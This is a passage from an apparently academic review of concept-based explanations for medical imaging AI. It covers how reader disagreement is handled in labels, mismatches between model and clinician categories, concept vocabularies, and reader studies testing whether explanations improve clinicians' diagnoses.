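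- *3D-Morphomics, Morphological Features on CT scans for lung nodule malignancy diagnosis* (2022) uses the median malignancy rating and drops nodules with a median of 3. This removes nodules that everyone found uncertain (3, 3, 3, 3) along with those that split the readers (2, 2, 4, 4). The cases that remain are easier than those in a clinic.
- *Synthetic Sampling for Multi-Class Malignancy Prediction* (2018) keeps only nodules that all four radiologists rated, which leaves 829 of 2,687, and uses the most common rating. Nodules that one radiologist did not rate disappear from the data.

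For their main dataset, Kalsi and colleagues had two radiologists read each scan and a third settle any disagreements. Using the third reader only for disagreements saves work, but if the first two make the same mistake, nobody checks it. A consensus discussion can bring out a detail that one reader missed, but a senior or more confident colleague may also sway the others, and the final label doesn't show which happened.

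Developers can instead keep every reader's answer and train on the proportions, so that washout seen by three of four radiologists becomes a label of 0.75. The label doesn't show why the readers disagreed. The fourth radiologist may have overlooked the washout or may apply a stricter definition. How sure each reader was is also lost, unless the readers recorded it separately.

A composition rule may still need a definite answer. Radiologists using LI-RADS count doubtful features as absent, and when they can't decide between two categories, they choose the less certain one, which usually means moving towards LR-3. This protects patients from a false diagnosis of definite cancer, but the final record no longer distinguishes doubtful washout from no washout. If a dataset also keeps each reader's findings, researchers can test a model separately on lesions where all the readers agreed. On those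 lesions, a different answer from the model is much more likely to be an error.

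## Where clinicians' and models' categories do not match

Two radiologists who disagree about whether a liver lesion shows washout usually mean the same thing by the word, but a model's "washout" category may cover a different set of images. If so, correcting the model's score for one patient won't resolve the disagreement, because it will recur in similar patients.

### Five kinds of mismatch

A model can merge categories that clinicians keep apart. *A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find earlier cases that match a given finding. For a CT scan of a kidney and ureter swollen with trapped urine, an existing model returned a patient with cysts in the centre of both kidneys. The two conditions can look alike, but trapped urine may need prompt treatment, while such cysts are usually harmless. Zhang and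 colleagues' model compares only the finding in question, whereas the existing model compares whole scans. On this pair of conditions, the new model's first result was right 17.2 percentage points more often than the strongest existing model's.

A model can also use several concepts for what clinicians treat as one finding. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) asked a radiologist to highlight diagnostic phrases in 100 reports. The resulting list of 28 concepts included near-duplicates such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". The model's top-scoring concept captured only 27.3% of the concepts in the reports. After the radiologist merged the 28 concepts into six, including mass, nodule and irregular hilum (the area where vessels and airways enter the lung), the figure rose to 97.1%.

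Part of that rise comes from how the measure works. If a report contains two of the phrases, a single top concept can capture at most half of them, and merging makes such reports rarer. The 97.1% may also include X-rays the model was trained on. But cancer detection also improved, from an F1 of 0.757 to 0.942 with the same type of classifier, so the duplicates had probably hurt performance.

Some models lack a finding that clinicians use. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 of the 14 labels in CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset, as concepts. It leaves out "fracture" because that label didn't fit any of the three disease groups the model was meant to predict, so a radiologist who sees a broken rib has no fracture score to correct.

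A model can also pick up a property that clinicians have no name for. Wu and colleagues cite work by Gichoya and colleagues, whose models predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT. Radiology reports have no term for whatever pattern makes this possible. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, give a reason to expect more such patterns. Radiologists look for edges, blobs, contrast and textures they can describe, while a network can respond to any regularity in a patch of pixels.

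Mismatches are hardest to notice when a model's label is a word that clinicians apply to different images. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents XpertXAI, a concept bottleneck model for six chest X-ray labels, including "lung cancer". This label was "lung lesion" in the original dataset, where a program assigned it from the wording of the reports. Because a benign nodule is also a lung lesion, a "lung cancer" prediction could match the dataset's label even when the patient's biopsy shows no cancer.

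A milder mismatch occurs when a model's score for a finding partly measures its extent. In 313 CT scans with outlined findings, Wu and colleagues' score for consolidation rose with the volume of the consolidation (a correlation of 0.58), while the score for nodules was only weakly correlated with their volume (0.17). Radiologists use "consolidation" for a small patch as well as a whole lobe, so a model that scores it partly by extent will tend to miss small patches.

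Clinicians can distinguish a category mismatch from ordinary misreadings by looking at many disputed images together. Errors with no common pattern suggest misreading. If most of the disputed "swollen kidneys" have cysts, the model has probably merged swelling and cysts into one category, and its developers need to change the categories or retrain it.

### From 11 findings to 376,194 phrases

Vocabularies differ enormously in size, partly because their developers start from different sources.

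| Vocabulary | Entries | Source | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal, by Rafferty and colleagues | 11 findings | One radiologist, who grouped phrases from reports | Chest X-rays |
| Hou and colleagues | 40 findings | Radiologists who reviewed guidelines | Liver CT |
| Zhang and colleagues | 69 abnormal findings | Reports, sorted by type of statement | Seven kinds of scan |
| Wu and colleagues | 376,194 phrases | Reports, split up by a language model | Chest and abdominal CT |

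Hou and colleagues' 40 findings describe a single organ, while Zhang and colleagues' 69 cover chest X-rays, chest and abdominal CT, brain MRI, and ultrasound of the breast, thyroid and liver. If no finding applies to more than one kind of scan, Zhang and colleagues' list has only about ten for each, so Hou and colleagues' list is much more detailed.

The entries in Wu and colleagues' bank are phrases, and many phrases can describe the same finding. The team matched 20,307 entries to RadLex, a standard radiology vocabulary, and these corresponded to only 361 findings, an average of about 56 phrases each. The matching was deliberately cautious and covered 5% of the bank, so the number of distinct findings in the rest is unknown.

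Distances between phrases in a language model can help a computer group them. Wu and colleagues measured these distances in their model, on a scale where identical directions are 0 apart and perpendicular ones about 1.41. Phrases for RadLex terms one link apart were 1.06 apart on average, and those for terms five links apart were 1.29 apart. Phrases thus tend to be farther apart in the model when their terms are farther apart in RadLex, but the relationship is loose (the rank correlation is 0.565). A computer could use the distances to suggest merges for a radiologist to review, but it would make many mistakes without that review.

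Each source has its own gaps. A single radiologist's list reflects one person's habits. Hou and colleagues built their catalogue around six common liver diseases, so it may lack findings that matter for other diseases. Reports contain only what radiologists chose to write down. Even Wu and colleagues' bank had no suitable phrase for most of their diagnoses, probably because many of those conditions don't show on a CT scan.

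### When a concept is already a diagnosis

CheXpert's labels include lung opacity and consolidation, which a radiologist sees on the X-ray. They also include pneumonia, which a doctor infers from such findings together with fever, cough and blood tests. Xu and colleagues use all three as concepts on the same level, so "pneumonia" can appear as a reason for their model's prediction.

The predictions in this experiment are themselves groups of CheXpert labels: problems of the heart and mediastinum, the lung tissue, and the pleura and lung structure. A patient with pneumonia belongs to the lung-tissue group by definition, unless the patient also has a more significant abnormality in another group. Correcting the pneumonia score therefore reveals most of the answer. Such results can show that the software handles corrections properly, but they are little evidence of how much a radiologist's findings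 would improve a diagnosis. Despite this link, the ordinary bottleneck predicted the right group for only 66.4% of patients.

XpertXAI's 17 concepts have a similar problem. Four of them belong to pleural effusion, and two of these describe visible signs. One is a change in the costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, and the other is the meniscus sign, the curved upper edge of the fluid. The remaining two are "fluid" and "effusion", and "effusion" just repeats the diagnosis. The only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what the term means. The 2024 model's 28 concepts for detecting lung cancer include "lung cancer" itself.

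XpertCausal corrects part of this by making cardiac failure the diagnosis and keeping the enlarged heart as a finding. But it treats both "infection" and "pneumonitis" (inflammation of the lung) as findings that point to pneumonia. "Unremarkable" is its only concept for the label "no relevant finding", which means that the patient has none of the other five. These three concepts inflate the mean AUROC for concepts only slightly, from 0.794 to 0.801. But they weaken the explanation, because a radiologist who reads "pneumonia, because of infection" has nothing new to look for on the image.

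A simple test for a concept is whether a radiologist could point to it without knowing anything else about the patient, which is possible for an opacity but not for an infection. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction throughout their vocabulary, separating the 69 abnormal findings from 42 anatomical structures and 28 pathological conditions.

The distinction between findings and diagnoses is not always clear. Pleural effusion is a diagnosis in XpertXAI, but most radiologists would call it a finding and look for its cause, such as heart failure. Developers therefore need to state the level at which their model places each item.

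### One radiologist's verdict on six explanations

Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertXAI with five other methods. XCBs is a concept model that extracts its concepts from radiology reports without an expert's input. CXR-LLaVA generates a report in ordinary language. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM produced heatmaps for a standard classifier trained on the same X-rays.

A program compared the text-based explanations for 3,590 X-rays with concepts from the original reports. A radiologist with more than ten years' experience also scored the explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with the cancer label and 20 healthy. The scale ran from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant).

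| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Radiologist, cancer | Radiologist, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | Mostly 3 | All 3 |
| XCBs | 0.588 | 0.854 | Often 2 or 3 | Lower, with false findings |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | Often low | Fairly good |
| Heatmaps | – | – | Mostly 0 | Mostly 0 |

On an X-ray with a mass at the hilum, XpertXAI listed "mass" and "irregular hilum" as its top two concepts. XCBs found the mass but also reported a consolidation that wasn't there, and scored 2. CXR-LLaVA missed the mass and suggested a collapsed lung.

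The comparison with XCBs favours XpertXAI in two ways. The program checked both models against phrases that a radiologist had chosen for XpertXAI, which was trained on them. It also counted five concepts per X-ray for XCBs but only two for XpertXAI, which gave XCBs more chances to produce false positives. The false findings that the radiologist noticed on healthy X-rays are better evidence of a weakness in XCBs.

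The heatmap scores also need careful interpretation because a score of 0 could reflect either a bad heatmap or a bad classifier. The radiologist judged whether each heatmap made clinical sense, and many heatmaps highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. If the classifier relied on those areas, the heatmaps were faithful explanations of a bad model.

XpertXAI also predicted the six labels best, with an F1 of 0.866, compared with 0.792 for XCBs and 0.740 for the standard classifier. But when a small neural network made the final prediction instead of a decision tree, XpertXAI's F1 was 0.688, the lowest of all. When the same team tested the decision-tree design again in the XpertCausal study, with 11 concepts and different labels, its F1 was 0.680.

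The radiologist's only criticism of XpertXAI was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. Radiologists separate the two by size, usually at 3 cm. Rafferty and colleagues cropped the X-rays and resized them all to the same number of pixels, which discards the exact scale, so the model may not have had the information it needed to apply this cutoff.

### Concepts mined from capsule endoscopy

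In *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023) looked for concepts in unlabelled images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut. They trained an image generator on 200,000 of these images. The generator builds each image from a list of 512 numbers, and the researchers calculated 512 independent directions in which that list can change. Each direction is a candidate concept.

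A gastroenterologist with 28 years' experience then looked at example pictures for the candidates and named the useful ones. Five concerned disease: mild inflammation, severe inflammation, changes in the blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. Others showed the part of the gut, debris, fluid or the type of camera. The researchers left these out because they don't indicate disease, although a camera-type concept would help anyone checking a classifier for shortcuts.

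When a classifier labels a picture abnormal, a second network converts the picture into a list of 512 numbers, and the software explains the label by returning whichever of the five concepts is closest to that list. Neither step uses the classifier's internal values. If the classifier labeled a picture abnormal because of floating debris, the software could still only return inflammation, blood vessels, an ulcer or a polyp. The explanation may describe the patient correctly, but it isn't evidence of what the classifier used. Vats and colleagues also assume that each picture shows only one relevant concept, and they don't report how often the chosen concept is correct.

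The naming step is the more promising part, because reviewing examples of 512 candidates takes an expert far less time than labelling 200,000 images. But the names come from generated images, so someone would still need to check them against a sample of real images, for example to confirm that the candidate named "ulcer" corresponds to ulcers.

### Can foundation models replace expert labels?

Another way to save experts' time is to keep their list of concepts and let a large pretrained model decide which images show each one. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones on three sets of images. The table shows the best labelling model for each set. Precision is the share of its positive labels that were right, and recall the share of true cases it found.

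| Images | Concepts | Best labeller | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity faces | 39 | LLaVA | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 42 | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The poor result on shapes is surprising, since the concepts are as basic as colours and simple forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings differ too much from the photographs these models learned from. Medical scans could cause the same problem for a general-purpose model.

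The researchers also trained bottlenecks on the automatic labels. On faces, one that used CLIP predicted the celebrity's gender with an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a bottleneck with human labels. However, its concept score was only 0.41, while the bottleneck with human labels scored 0.75. (The paper calls this score an AUROC, but many of its values are far below 0.5, so it probably uses a different scale.) A developer who looked only at the final prediction would have chosen the model with the lower concept score.

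Human labels did better on some measures but worse on leakage. On bird images, the bottleneck model with human labels had a leakage score of 0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the models with automatic labels.

None of these images is medical, and the labelling models were small, so newer models may well do better. In the *CheXpercept* tests, the better general-purpose models correctly recognised whether a common chest finding was present about nine times in ten. That could be good enough for labelling effusions, but it doesn't show how well the models would label washout or a capsule on liver CT. The quality of automatic labels varied so much between the three sets that a developer would need to measure it for every finding on a clinician-labelled sample before training on the rest. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label the concepts on which the automatic labels are poor.

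### Holding the model to clinicians' terms

One response to all these mismatches is to require the model to use clinicians' categories. The best argument for this is that clinicians can then check and correct the model without learning anything new. It can also take little of their time. The radiologist who supplied XpertXAI's concepts needed about 20 minutes, and a program then found the corresponding phrases in tens of thousands of reports.

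Using clinicians' terms does not have to reduce a model's accuracy either. XpertCausal performed better with links between findings and diseases that a radiologist specified than with links learned from data, and Wu and colleagues' CT probes stayed as accurate on average when restricted to phrases that clinicians accept as evidence.

Using the right words is only part of how radiologists convince one another. Kaufman and Kirsh observed seven radiologists and six residents (doctors training in radiology) as they explained 12 chest X-rays to colleagues. The explanations usually moved through four steps:

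1. Point to a region of the image.
2. Name the finding there, and if necessary describe what makes it that finding.
3. Draw a conclusion, or list the possible diagnoses.
4. Relate the conclusion to the patient's situation and suggest what to do next.

In a simplified example, a radiologist points to a blob and says it might be a ground-glass opacity because of its hazy shape. Given the pandemic, that suggests an infection such as COVID, and the radiologist would order a CT scan. The radiologists expressed doubt at every step, with phrases such as "might be", and could raise alternatives at any point, for instance that the blob was an artefact.

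Most concept bottleneck models include only the finding's name and the conclusion, though some add the region. They usually lack the description that supports the name, such as "hazy" for a ground-glass opacity. This description would be a useful extra level at the bottom of a hierarchy. Two people who disagree about whether an area is a ground-glass opacity may still agree that it is hazy, and can then see that they disagree about where the term applies.

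Kaufman and Kirsh did not test whether models that explain themselves in this order help anyone. Radiologists also don't always discover things in the order they explain them, so the order is partly a matter of presentation. A language model could convincingly imitate all four steps after another network had made the diagnosis in some other way.

### Letting experts choose the terms or learn new ones

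The other response starts with the model. Data often support several sets of concepts equally well, so developers can find many of them and let an expert choose. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) generate many bottleneck models with different concepts, discard the inaccurate ones, and pick a small, varied selection for the expert.

The most successful way of picking starts with one random proposal and then repeatedly adds

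argmax_c min_{p ∈ P} D(c, p),

where P holds the proposals picked so far and D measures how much two proposals differ. In words, it adds the proposal whose nearest neighbour in the selection is as far away as possible. Suppose the first proposal is in the selection, a second disagrees with it about 5 patients in 100, and a third about 40. The third goes in next, because the second would offer the expert almost the same concepts again.

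Brown and colleagues first tried this on artificial data that exactly seven sets of three concepts could explain. With 20 proposals, their method found six of the seven, while a standard clustering method found one. All seven sets classify the data correctly, so an expert can pick the most meaningful one without losing accuracy, which is the best case for letting experts choose. The model also uses the chosen concepts in its calculations, which it does not do with names added after training.

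The second test used vital signs from 2,252 time points in hospital records. The true concepts were whether heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level had crossed their danger thresholds, and a patient needed urgent attention if at least two had. The method found four of the five concepts and missed blood pressure. A program decided whether each proposed concept matched a true one, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians would recognise good proposals or agree on which to choose. This test also used no images, and a heart rate threshold is much easier to interpret than a pattern in a scan.

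Experts can also learn a concept that has no name yet. The best argument for teaching them such concepts is that medical vocabularies are unfinished. Clinicians disagree about many existing terms, and some useful patterns may have no name. A vocabulary restricted to today's findings could never reveal these patterns. Clinicians could introduce a new pattern by following the radiologists' steps, pointing to the region and describing what is visible there before agreeing on a name. If several clinicians can then find the same pattern in new images without the model's help, it becomes a finding they can check. A pattern that only the model can detect, like the one that reveals a patient's race, would fail this test however well it predicted disease.

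The two responses can work together. Brown and colleagues' method lets an expert keep the concepts that already make sense and ask for others that would complete the set. A radiologist could keep washout and the capsule, for example, and review only the proposals for missing concepts. In their hospital data, however, when the breathing-rate concept was kept, the method found only one or two of the remaining four concepts.

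## Reader studies: do clinicians decide better with these explanations?

An explanation that uses clinicians' own terms doesn't necessarily improve their diagnoses. Researchers test whether it does in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose images under different conditions. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare how well clinicians do when they see only the model's diagnosis with how well they do when they also see the explanation. If researchers instead compare against clinicians working without the model, they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model's diagnosis.

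In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Most of the 6-point gain came from the prediction. The heatmap added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When an explanation prompted a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

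*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern for estimating the age of a fetus from ultrasound. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, judged 65 images at each stage. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they received the model's estimate. Adding prototype-based explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, but that further drop could easily be chance. The analysis treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, so it may have missed a small benefit that comparing each clinician's own results across stages would have detected.

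### A review of 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models. Of these, 37 used heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input. The median study had only 10 evaluators. The table gives the direction of the results, counting only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

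| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong advice. This outcome matters most for tracing errors, but it has the fewest studies and the least favourable results.

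The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions probably overstate the benefit. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although nearly all of it came from the model's prediction rather than its explanation. They also list the endoscopy study by Storås and colleagues among those that measured decisions, but that study collected opinions and did not test diagnoses. The study they call the most rigorous, whose results favour explanations by example, had 118 participants who were not medical experts.

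### Ratings of concept explanations

The review classifies six of the 51 studies as concept-based. The largest, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used a modified version of the fetal-ultrasound model that goes from outlines to properties to a decision. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 46 clinicians in six hospitals judged its explanations of anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases, and the outlines alone useful in 72.4%.

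These ratings are good and come from a large group working in real clinics. But a clinician can find an explanation useful and still make the same decision, and the review does not list this study among those that measured decisions or safety. Researchers could measure an objective outcome by counting how often the operator's next image meets the standard, with and without the model's explanation of why the previous one fell short.

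In an endoscopy study by Storås and colleagues, three of the five gastroenterologists were positive about ordinary heatmaps and two about heatmaps for individual concepts. Asked which type of explanation they preferred, one chose ordinary heatmaps, one a chart of concepts, one either kind of heatmap depending on the purpose, one a combination, and one no explanations at all. The review by Ud Din and colleagues reports that the gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps, but the evidence for this is weaker than the review suggests. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods don't yet meet the requirements for clinical use, though developers can learn from them.

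The review's most direct contrast between types of explanation comes from prostate MRI. In two studies by Gulum and colleagues, each with 10 radiologists, heatmaps did not improve lesion detection, and the radiologists rated the heatmaps poorly because they often marked the wrong place. Hamm and colleagues instead gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations, and the radiologists' understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring lesions improved.

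Ud Din and colleagues take this as a sign that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. They may be right, but the studies also differed in design and readers. A heatmap that marks the wrong place may come from a model that has missed the lesion, and naming concepts would not fix that error. To isolate the effect of explanation type, researchers would have to test both kinds of explanation on the same predictions.

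### Naming the signs of melanoma

Dermatology has larger experiments, partly because dermatologists already use named criteria for melanoma. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counts 26 papers on explaining skin cancer models, eight of which use text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that detects criteria such as grey patterns, white lines, or black dots at the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria, a fixed counting rule much like that of LI-RADS. For each criterion, the clinician sees its name, its outline on the image and whether the evidence is strong.

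The readers were 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each decided whether 15 images (one of them a repeat) showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart: first unaided, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the criteria.

Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw the criteria. The second increase was not statistically significant. With the criteria, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Yet adding the criteria raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%.

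Their trust was also no higher when the model reported strong evidence for at least one criterion (an average of 6.95 on a scale from 1 to 10) than when it didn't (6.96).

Clinicians' agreement with the model rose from 77.1% to 79.5% overall. On images the model got wrong, it rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though that increase could be due to chance. Since the model was right on 81% of the test images, this implies that clinicians accepted about 1.5 more correct diagnoses and 0.9 more wrong ones per 100 images. An explanation that only made the advice more persuasive would produce the same pattern. Each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses, too few to show reliably whether the criteria helped any individual clinician reject them.

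The dermatologists who labelled the training images knew each lesion's diagnosis, so their labels may partly reflect it. One dermatologist labelled most of the moles "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless lesion that looks like melanoma, and this became the model's most common explanation for moles. A clinician can't check it on the image, because it presupposes that the lesion is harmless. When clinician and model both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the model somewhat more when their criteria overlapped more (a correlation of 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative.

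### A small gain in the eye-tracking study

A later experiment did find more accurate diagnoses with explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists judge 16 images each, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant gain. At 16 images each, 2.8 points is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

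The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the better result: the new model was more accurate (86.5%), it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. If the shorter explanation made the difference, a long list of findings could be worse than one well-chosen finding.

The gain may also come from repetition, because each dermatologist judged the same 16 images twice, always with the explanations second. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology research to argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, but dermatologists might also improve by getting used to the task and the model. A control group that saw the model's diagnosis without explanations both times would show how much of the gain came from repetition. The gain was also not significant among the 25 dermatologists tested with a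 dedicated eye tracker (84.0% to 86.3%), though that group was small.

This model apparently predicts the diagnosis and the criteria through separate outputs, so the diagnosis is no longer based on the criteria, as it was in 2024. The dermatologists may have benefited from an explanation that did not describe how the model reached its diagnosis, so better decisions by readers are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

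Eye tracking showed that, with the plain diagnosis, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The explanations evidently did not stop dermatologists from looking closely, although part of the increase may reflect having more on the screen.

The table compares the four experiments that separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model's answer.

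| Task and explanation | Clinicians | Unaided | Model's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, heatmap | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of a fetus, prototypes | 10 | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days' error | 14.3 days' error |
| Melanoma, all detected criteria | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, most confident explanation | 76 | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Wherever researchers measured unaided performance, the model's answer helped far more than the explanation did.

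### Accurate words for a wrong diagnosis

Explanations can have opposite effects on clinicians' decisions when a model's advice is right and when it is wrong, and average accuracy can hide this. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured the two effects separately. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which a model suggested one condition, such as pneumonia or collapsed lung tissue. The suggestion came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both, for 20 X-rays each.

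The researchers selected the X-rays so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists also rated how factually accurate each explanation was. The free text resembled sentences in a radiology report, with details such as the location and severity of a finding, but the diagnosis did not depend on it.

On average, participants ranked the text-only version highest, text with a heatmap a close second, and heatmaps alone last. They judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate.

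Accuracy across all X-rays did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less than those with both. Kayser (2025), whose thesis *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* includes this study, concludes that over-reliance on text led to more diagnostic errors. That holds when the advice was wrong but not across all X-rays, because the extra agreement with the advice helped when it was right.

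Text explanations did the most harm when they were accurate but the model's suggestion was wrong. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than if they had received no explanation. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. Its explanations, which the radiologists rated highly, misled participants into agreeing. The software writes the text after predicting the condition, so the text tends to describe whatever supports that prediction.

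Models built on findings can fail in the same way. Suppose a model reports LR-5 for a patient who isn't at high risk of liver cancer, although LI-RADS applies only to high-risk patients. The radiologist confirms arterial hyperenhancement and washout and accepts the diagnosis. If all the findings are correct, checking them won't expose a wrong diagnosis and can make it more convincing.

Inaccurate explanations, by contrast, helped participants notice wrong suggestions but also led them to doubt correct ones. When explanation and suggestion were both accurate or both inaccurate, combining text and heatmap worked best, outperforming text alone by 7.1 points and heatmaps alone by 4.5. The heatmap may let readers check whether the model relied on the area the text describes. This favours showing each finding with its location, although participants took 43 seconds per X-ray with the combination,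 compared with 36 with the suggestion alone.

### Helping clinicians reject wrong advice

An explanation can help people spot a model's mistakes only if they have their own intuitions about the task to compare it with. Chen (2025), in *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, derives this from diagrams of what a person knows about the task, the model and the model's errors. Someone who can't recognise washout, for example, has to take a model's washout score on trust and can't use it to judge the diagnosis.

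If this is right, named findings should help experienced clinicians most, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the criteria (correlation 0.2). The eye-tracking study found no such relationship, but it measured years of experience rather than how much dermoscopy participants did.

Chen also tested eight radiologists on prostate MRI with a model that outlined suspected cancers but named no concepts. In the first experiment, they diagnosed 75 cases before and after seeing the model's prediction. In the second, after receiving feedback on their own performance, they diagnosed 100 cases with the prediction visible from the start. On average, they did better with the model than without it, and better still in the second experiment, but they did not do as well as the model alone in either experiment.

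In the melanoma studies, clinicians with explanations were also less accurate on average than the model alone. A clinician could therefore raise their score by always agreeing with the model, but their check would then catch none of its errors. Researchers need to report separately how often clinicians reject wrong diagnoses and how often they keep correct ones.

The studies that test wrong advice give little reason to expect that more detail helps. Ud Din and colleagues describe several of them:

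- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the results do not depend on one model's faults.
- Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model. Accuracy was lower with the more detailed versions than with the simplest one, and trust did not change.
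- Gallée and colleagues showed six clinicians scores for named attributes together with prototypes. Confidence rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

The review discusses the last study as evidence against heatmap-like methods, but that study used scores for named attributes, which are much closer to concept explanations. None of the five studies in the review's table of concept methods appears among those that considered safety. The review's suggestion that concept-based explanations support decisions without making clinicians complacent therefore goes beyond its evidence.

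Asking clinicians to weigh evidence on both sides looks more promising. In a study of 10 clinicians by Cabitza and colleagues, accuracy improved when explanations presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and trust better matched how reliable the advice was. In another of the group's studies, with 16 clinicians, showing similar earlier cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both groups were small, but presenting evidence on both sides would suit models with a composition rule. For a 25 mm liver lesion, a model could print "arterial hyperenhancement and washout present, capsule absent" instead of only the two findings that support LR-5, so the radiologist would know what to look for before accepting the diagnosis.

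### In clinical use

Clinicians may behave differently with real patients than in a reader study. Ud Din and colleagues classify only four of the 51 studies as tests in real or nearly real clinical work, and two of these had opposite results. In one, Carlile and colleagues gave a model's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays to 45 emergency physicians during the COVID-19 pandemic, who did not change their diagnoses. In the other, Liu and colleagues report better grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound at three centres.

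Both used heatmaps, so neither shows what effect named findings would have in a busy department. The fetal-ultrasound study did use named findings, but its published ratings concern usefulness. The review also found no study that followed clinicians over time. Over several weeks, radiologists may start to ignore explanations that at first made them look twice, or they may learn which findings the model tends to misread. None of the studies measured whether patients fared better.

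### Findings in levels or in a flat list

None of these experiments compared findings arranged in levels with the same findings in a flat list. The melanoma model uses a rule to get from criteria to a diagnosis, but the clinicians saw the criteria side by side. The fetal-ultrasound model has several levels, but clinicians rated its explanations without a flat version for comparison. Whether levels help clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis therefore remains untested.

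Organizing an explanation into levels could improve or worsen radiologists' decisions. A radiologist could check the few findings just below the diagnosis and open the details only where something looked wrong. That would keep the explanation short, which may have helped in the eye-tracking study. Levels could also reveal a faulty step that a flat list hides, such as a correct outline followed by a wrong property score. But each additional level gives the radiologist more statements to confirm, and in the chest X-ray study, accurate statements made a wrong diagnosis more convincing. A radiologist might also accept a plausible upper level and never open the level below it, where the mistake is.

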